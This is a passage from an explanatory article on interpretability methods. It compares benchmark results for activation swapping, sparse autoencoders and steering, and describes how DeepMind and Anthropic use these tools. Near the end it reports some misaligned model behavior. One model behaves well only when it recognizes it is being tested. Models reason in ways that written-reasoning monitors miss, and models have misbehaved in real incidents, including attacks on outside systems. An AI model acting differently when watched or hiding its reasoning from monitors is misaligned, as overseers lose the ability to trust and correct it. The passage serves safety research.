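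The researchers compared five ways of dividing an activation. They swapped the whole activation, single neurons, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most), features from publicly released sparse autoencoders, or a subspace learned by alignment search. For neurons, principal components and autoencoder features, they trained a mask that selects which units to swap. These are some of the scores, in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses:

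| What the method swaps | Position of the right answer, Gemma 2 2B | Continent of a city, Gemma 2 2B | Carried digit, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace from alignment search | 76 (88) | 75 (85) | 54 (65) |
| Selected neurons | 63 (80) | 66 (71) | 47 (58) |
| Selected principal components | 64 (81) | 63 (70) | 37 (56) |
| Selected autoencoder features | 54 (70) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| Whole activation | 43 (74) | 48 (62) | 35 (45) |

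The first column uses the easier questions from ARC, a collection of school science questions. The benchmark tests autoencoders on 16 combinations of task, variable and model. With scores averaged over layers, alignment search beat autoencoder features in 15 of the 16, and its average lead over all 16 was 14 points. Plain neurons beat autoencoder features in all 16, by an average of 7 points. Principal components did slightly worse than autoencoder features in all six RAVEL comparisons, so Mueller and colleagues are not quite right to describe autoencoder features as the worst choice apart from the whole activation.

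For the letter that the model will answer, swapping the whole activation reached 100% at the best layer in several tests. This score is uninformative because swapping at a late layer copies the source's answer in any case.

No method did well on the carried digit. Scores were at chance in Gemma 2 and only somewhat better in Llama 3.1. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not use a carried digit, or may store it in a form that directions cannot capture. Claude 3.5 Haiku's attribution graph shows separate paths for addition, which is consistent with the first possibility, although Haiku is a different model. Alignment search can show that a hypothesis fits badly, but researchers still have to propose a better one.

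### Ranking components against a known circuit

Another part of the benchmark ranks the connections between components. Its distance measure, unlike the recovery score reported for Matryoshka attribution, counts recovered shares above 1 as errors. If f(k) is the recovered share when we keep the fraction k of the connections, the distance is

∫ |1 − f(k)| dk,

with k running from 0 to 1. A set of components that doubles the model's preference at every size gets a distance of 1, and one that reproduces the preference exactly gets 0.

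One of the tested methods keeps a connection if the output of one component closely resembles the input of the next, and it uses no intervention or contrasting prompt. Its distances (lower is better) ranged from 0.22 to 0.83, compared with 0.68 to 0.75 for random rankings and 0.00 to 0.22 for a gradient-based approximation of patching on the same tasks. Similarity between components was therefore a poor substitute for estimating their effects.

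The methods rank differently in a small network that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit. The score is how often a true connection ranks above a false one, with 0.5 as chance. The similarity method and the gradient-based approximation both scored 0.71, while exact patching of one connection at a time scored 0.28. The researchers point out that exact patching was so slow that they used fewer examples for it, and that it measures each connection as if the others did not matter. Exact patching correctly measures each connection's individual effect, but ranking connections by these effects did not recover the circuit.

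### Detecting and steering concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests whether methods can find a concept in a text and make a model write about it. It uses 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The supervised methods receive 144 examples per concept, half with the concept and half without it. The detection test also includes texts that use a related word in another sense, such as a text about a bank that lends money when the concept is river banks.

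In the steering test, the model receives an ordinary instruction while the method changes its activations. A language model then gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

An answer that gets 2, 2 and 1 points in the three categories scores 1.5 overall. An answer that gets 0 in any category scores 0, so a method cannot score well just by making the model repeat the concept's name.

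Difference-in-means is the simplest of the supervised methods. It averages the activations for texts with the concept, subtracts the average for texts without it, and uses the result w as the concept's direction. To steer the model, it changes the activation h to h + αw, where α sets the strength.

Prompting the model to mention the concept steered it best, and fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples, came second. Only one method that changes activations came close, a new one that trains a single direction for both detection and steering. Difference-in-means was among the best detectors. Sparse autoencoders did worse than difference-in-means on both tests.

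These results show how well each method controls a model, which is different from explaining its predictions. Adding a direction for baseball may make a model write about baseball, but it doesn't show that this direction influenced anything the model wrote before. Prompting does best on the steering test without identifying any internal cause. Failed steering is more informative, because if amplifying a feature labelled "baseball" never produces anything about baseball, the claim that this feature caused an answer about baseball needs other evidence.

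In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoders with more interpretable features steer better. They trained 90 autoencoders on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured interpretability by how well a language model could name the features, and steering by AxBench's procedure.

The researchers compared every pair of autoencoders and found a rank correlation of 0.30 between interpretability and steering performance. If we ignore ties, the more interpretable autoencoder also steered better in 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among autoencoders with about 50 active features per token and −0.22 among those with about 520, but each group had only 15 autoencoders and the negative value could easily be due to chance. A good naming score is therefore weak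 evidence that a feature will have the effect its name suggests.

### Whether the tests favor supervised methods

The tests favor methods that train on the variable in question. Alignment search trains on the same kind of swaps that the benchmark scores. Mueller and colleagues consider its win unsurprising and treat it as a reference for what unsupervised methods might achieve. LIBERTy, the test with generated job applications and medical posts, similarly favored the encoder trained on the task's labels.

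The comparison with neurons is fairer because neither neurons nor autoencoder features were trained on the variable, and both were selected with the same kind of mask. A shortage of data is unlikely to fully explain the gap between them. The autoencoder offers far more candidates, which could make selection harder with little data, and one of the multiple-choice datasets had only about 100 examples. But the gap was at least as large on the easier ARC questions, which number about 5,000.

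AxBench gives both supervised methods and autoencoders an advantage. The supervised methods get labeled examples, while the concepts come from the published labels of the autoencoders' own features, so each autoencoder should have a feature for every concept it has to detect. But if a label is wrong, the test counts the labeling mistake as a failure of the feature.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, therefore gave the autoencoders labels too. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, whose users attach tags such as "baseball". They counted a feature as predicting a tag for a post if it was active on more than some threshold share of the post's tokens. A feature that is active in every post about sports finds all the baseball posts but also many others, so their score penalizes both misses and false alarms. They dropped rare tags and features with little effect on the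 output, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the intervention strength separately for each match.

With this selection, autoencoder features steered Gemma 2 nearly as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, though prompting was still better. Even features chosen without regard to their effect on the output often produced the tagged topic. Bad names and poor selection probably account for much of the autoencoders' low score on AxBench. However, LoRA was scored on AxBench's concepts, while the autoencoders only had to steer toward the tags that their features matched best. Someone who needs one particular concept does not have that choice. Jørgensen and Hansen also had to use labeled data, which gives up some of the flexibility that is the main reason to use an autoencoder.

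Labels have also become cheap. Wu and colleagues report that each generated example in AxBench cost less than $0.00006, so 144 examples cost less than a cent. Avoiding labels therefore saves almost no money when a person can name the concept.

### Tests of discovery

Unsupervised methods have a clearer advantage when nobody knows what to look for. Researchers can test this by training a model to have a hidden goal and asking other people to find it. Those people cannot prepare labeled examples in advance because they do not know the goal.

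Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a test of this kind, in which AI agents investigated a model that had been trained to misbehave. Agents with access to natural language autoencoders did better than agents with the baseline tools, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. This result is compatible with the high rate of false claims in the generated texts, because an investigator can check many leads and discard most of them. Someone who relies on one text to explain one answer is not protected from false claims in this way.

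Nanda (2025) draws the same distinction in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's work at Google DeepMind. Sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting hypotheses the team had not expected. But when the team already had a concept in mind and wanted to detect or change it, autoencoders did worse than simple classifiers and directions computed from contrasting prompts.

### Combining the two approaches

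The obvious way to combine the two approaches is to propose causes with an unsupervised method and then test them by intervention. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describe a preliminary study of this kind. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-option questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when each question followed a statement of the user's intent to cause harm.

The researchers used learned features to trace the difference. Features that detect harm interacted with a refusal feature in the attention heads, which made these heads attend less to the correct answer. Pushing the refusal feature in the negative direction raised accuracy to 93%, so the learned features helped the researchers find a useful place to intervene. Because they pushed the feature in the negative direction, the experiment does not show how much accuracy would recover if the feature were merely absent.

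Researchers can also use interventions to choose among features before anyone interprets them. Wang and colleagues amplify one feature and measure how much this changes

C = −(1/k) Σ log pⱼ,

where the sum runs over the k most probable next tokens and pⱼ is the probability of token j. They keep features that change C the most in either direction. Compared with an earlier criterion that also uses the output, this improved steering scores by an average of 52.5%. Part of the gain may come from the procedure, which tries several groups of features for each autoencoder and keeps the group that steers best.

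A lower C does not always mean greater confidence, although the paper interprets it that way. If k is 2 and the probabilities change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1, the model becomes more certain, but C rises from 0.69 to 1.20. The selection still works because it ignores the sign of the change in C.

Among the selected features, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to about zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is irrelevant for the most effective features and may be harmful. However, selecting only features with strong effects narrows the range of effects, which tends to weaken any correlation, so their data do not establish that interpretability is harmful. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer the model, which gives another way to choose features.

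The two approaches can be combined more closely by including the effect on the output in the training objective. In the earlier example with activations close to (3, 3), ordinary training favored the diagonal direction, although the next layer used only the first number. If we instead train the autoencoder to reproduce only what the next layer uses, the direction (1, 0) needs 3 units of activation, for a penalty of 3λ, while the diagonal needs 4.24 units, for a penalty of 4.24λ. Training then favors (1, 0), the direction that matters for the output. However, the features no longer record the second number, so studying another output that depends on it would require new training.

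Researchers can also change the network so that interventions on its features become easier to interpret. Rountree and colleagues did this with concept vectors, and Miller and colleagues with nearly perpendicular features, but their results apply only to the altered networks.

### Choosing a method for a question

The methods in this table answer different questions, so a person with a particular prediction to explain should start with the question column.

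| Method family | What a person supplies | Access | Cost | Question it can answer | Typical error | How to notice the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values and other input scores | replacement values; a causal graph for causal versions | outputs | many runs, up to 2ⁿ sets of n inputs | How much did each input contribute? | the score reflects unrealistic inputs or a wrong graph | the score changes under another plausible replacement or graph |
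| Actual causes | equations that link the features, or a masking value | outputs; also weights for the search by ranges | exponential in the worst case | Which minimal set of features brought about the decision? | the equations or masks are wrong | other plausible equations or masks give other causes |
| Concept edits and matching | a concept, and edited or similar texts | outputs | writing or finding texts, then one run each | What if this concept had been different? | something else in the text changed too | independent readers label both texts |
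| Activation patching | two prompts, a site and an output measure | activations | one run per site | Does this site carry the difference between the prompts? | it misses a backup or uses an idle pathway | joint patches, or separate patches of each part of a direction |
| Alignment search | an algorithm and labeled pairs of inputs | activations and gradients | new training for each variable | Where does the network store this variable? | the search fits a wrong algorithm | equally high scores on untrained networks, or failure on new inputs |
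| Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs | names for the features, and tests afterward | activations; also weights for graphs | long initial training, then little per prompt | Which internal features may have led to this output? | a wrong name, or a feature without the claimed effect | interventions in the original network, and a second training run |
| Natural language autoencoders | sample summaries to start training | activations and a trainable copy of the model | training of two model copies | What information may this activation contain? | false details | checks against the prompt, and independent experiments |

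Explaining one prediction may take several rows of the table. For a rejected loan, a lender could compute the actual causes of the rejection from the application, then patch activations to see whether the network represents the applicant's gender. A developer who doesn't know why a chat model refused a harmless request might start with an attribution graph, pick a suspicious feature, and suppress it on that prompt.

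### How developers use these tools

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recommend judging methods by tasks with measurable results, such as finding a model's hidden goal or the smallest prompt change that stops it from deceiving. They advise starting with the simplest tools, such as prompting, classifiers on activations and reading the model's written reasoning, and trying more complex ones only if these fail.

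Their experience with sparse autoencoders led to this change. The team spent much of 2024 improving how accurately autoencoders rebuilt activations from few features, but in hindsight could not tell how much a lower error mattered. Practical tasks were more informative. The researchers had predicted that a classifier built on a few autoencoder features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model. However, they had helped to reveal unexpected things, such as internal signals for whether a model can recall facts about a person. The team still saw some use in autoencoders, but reduced its work on them because the benefits did not justify the effort the field was putting in.

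Its main example comes from Anthropic. In tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior fell to 0% because the model recognized that it was being tested. Anthropic researchers computed the difference between activations on a prompt about a test and on one about real use. When they subtracted this difference while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. Autoencoder features worked no better than this single pair of prompts. Nanda, Engels and colleagues note that side effects of the intervention are hard to rule out in such experiments. The 8% rate was measured on the altered model, and it estimates the behavior of a model unaware of being tested only if the subtracted direction represents little besides that awareness.

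They also list self-repair among the obstacles to full reverse engineering, saying it prevents researchers from getting clean information from causal interventions. This is too pessimistic for a single prediction if researchers know which backup component to hold fixed, though finding that component in a large model may be hard.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since made a similar move and now concentrates on work that could help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is that the team needs to find out why models misbehaved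 in real incidents, including attacks on outside computer systems, which often requires finding the cause of one particular action.

Anthropic's team has found it difficult to fully explain a model's mechanisms but has had more success translating activations into text. It already runs monitors based on such translations in production, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.
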